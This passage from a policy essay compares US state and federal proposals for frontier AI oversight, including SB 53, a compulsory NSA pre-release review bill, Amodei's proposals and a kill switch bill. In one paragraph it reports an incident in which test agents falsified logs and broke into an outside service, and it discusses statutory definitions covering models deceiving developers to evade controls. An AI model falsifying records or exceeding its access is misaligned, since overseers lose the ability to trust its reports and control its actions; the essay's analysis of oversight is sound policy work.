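Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53, as McGuireWoods (2025) notes, and New York's law doesn't let private citizens sue either. Both legislatures reduced the penalties from earlier versions. California's maximum had been $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. New York's had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company above the $500 million threshold, so the embarrassment of a lawsuit over safety might worry these companies more.

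California also narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident, mostly to events that cause actual harm. According to Mayer Brown (2025), the definition covers loss of control that kills or injures someone. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

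This definition might not cover the summer's best-known accident. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* describes an independent review which found that hundreds of OpenAI's test agents had organised themselves, falsified logs and broken into Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, so the incident would count only if the deception had raised the risk of a catastrophe enough, and the developer would probably be the first to judge that. A legislature that wants to learn from near misses, as aviation does, needs a wider definition.

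*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends SB 53 as a way to produce evidence. Legislating too early may entrench bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions but makes them disclose the evidence, so later laws can be better informed. This is a sensible reason to start with disclosure, if someone reads the evidence and acts on it. The report expects California to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

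Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and observe that new laws increasingly treat such frameworks as a way to hold companies accountable. But California lets a company make a material change to its framework, even one that weakens it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This makes the change public, which the Seoul commitments did not do.

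Congress might replace these state laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a bipartisan draft would block states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. The FRONTIER Act would regulate this instead and require outside audits. Companies would gain a single set of rules, but if Congress blocked the state laws without passing the FRONTIER Act, the duty to follow a published framework could disappear.

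### Should government review be compulsory?

None of these routes requires a developer to show a model to the government before releasing it. Executive Order 14409 created a review, but a voluntary one. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, and Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, introduced the American AI Security Act in the House on 10 November 2026 to make review compulsory. MeriTalk describes how it would work:

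1. The Commerce Department writes regulations that settle the details, in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA.
2. Before releasing a covered model, or deploying one it has substantially modified, the developer gives the NSA access to it, along with information about its training, safety tests and release plans.
3. The NSA has 30 days, with one possible extension of 30 more, to examine whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.
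4. The developer generally has to carry out the NSA's recommendations before it can release the model.
5. If the government misses its deadline, the developer may release the model anyway.

Gottheimer argues that private evaluators can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. The bill would also require developers to take part, closing the main gap in the voluntary scheme.

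The deadline protects developers from indefinite delay, but the NSA may not finish a review if it has too few staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized a different plan for the same reason. Under that plan, CAISI would have to evaluate models, but developers could release them if it didn't finish in time. The requirement would bind companies only as far as CAISI could keep up with their releases. The NSA has far more staff than CAISI, but it would also have to review substantial modifications, and developers modify their models often. Congress would need to fund the work and could require the NSA to publish how many reviews it failed to complete.

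Dario Amodei's proposals go further. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, he rejects a general pause but argues that development must slow down enough to be safe. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what he wants Congress to require:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
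- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a release, or even a training run, through a defined legal process.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A much more capable model would have to wait before helping to build its successors, to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
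- The law would limit how fast capabilities could advance across the industry, so that safety measures could keep up.

Amodei's main argument against relying on voluntary promises is that one company's defection could endanger the public even if all the others behaved well. The accord can't remove this risk, since several large developers never signed it.

### Sacks's objections, and the case for staying voluntary

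*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that President Trump's adviser David Sacks bases his charge of "regulatory capture" on fixed costs, which he considers unworkable for the many small custom models that businesses use. Limiting the rules to the largest developers, as the state laws do, would address most of this objection.

However, VandeHei and Allen write that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that people can download and alter. Congress could exempt small developers, but that would leave some of that danger in place, and covering them would strengthen Sacks's objection.

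Amodei's plan would give Anthropic some advantage, because it already has embedded evaluators and is trying a 14-day waiting period, so it would have to change less than some rivals. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek account of Amodei's essay, reports that companies would still be liable for harm even if they had followed the new rules, and that states could impose stricter rules than the federal ones. These provisions don't look like an attempt to protect big companies, since a company seeking legal protection would more likely have asked for the opposite.

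Sacks had made a different argument in August, against a proposal for a "FINRA for AI". FINRA is a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision, much as NERC regulates the grid. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026), a partisan article supporting Sacks, quotes him calling the idea a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that models would wait in line for approval, that the body would really answer to the government, and that China would win the race.

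Delay is the most serious problem. The FAA and the Food and Drug Administration can take years to approve a product, as Sacks says, but the Gottheimer–Lawler bill limits each review to 60 days. Repeated reviews of modified models could still add up to a long delay, and users could be less safe while a security fix waited for approval. A sensible law would let developers release urgent fixes before submitting them for review.

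President Trump also argues that strict rules would let China catch up. Amodei proposes restricting China's access to chips and data centres so that American companies can go more slowly without losing their lead. That might work, but only if the government enforces the export controls well, and delay would hurt developers either way.

Compulsory review could also make developers less candid with government testers. The NSA would therefore do better to leave the informal work to CAISI and use its legal powers mainly when a company refuses to take part or to fix a serious flaw.

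Some critics think Amodei's plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). An advantage of the ban is that developers would find it hard to satisfy with paperwork, but Congress would have to define superintelligence precisely enough for a court to recognise it.

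Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Newsweek that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to reach the 290 and 67 votes required to override a veto. Compulsory review will therefore probably need support from some Republicans, or the president, to become law before 2029.

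### Which of these come close to design rules?

The state disclosure laws and the compulsory tests leave a developer free to choose its training methods, but the Gottheimer–Lawler bill could still produce design rules in practice. If the NSA recommended removing certain biology papers from a model's training data, and the developer couldn't release the model until it had done so, the NSA would be setting a design requirement for that model. The Commerce Department could reduce this risk by having the NSA state which danger the developer must remove and letting the developer choose how.

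Amodei's waiting period comes closer, because it would temporarily bar a developer from using its newest model to help build the next one. It wouldn't affect the new model's architecture or training data, and the developer could keep using older models in the meantime.

The closest case is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, planned to introduce in the House in July 2026. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, and would require companies to build the technical means to do so. Like the rule that a car must have a foot brake, the bill requires a particular feature but leaves the engineering to the company.

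The kill switch requirement seems easy to meet, and well worth the effort, for a model that runs only on the developer's own servers. But nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. If the law also applied to models with public weights, it could in effect ban publishing the weights of the most capable ones. Congress should decide openly whether to do that, rather than leave the question to the definition of a kill switch.
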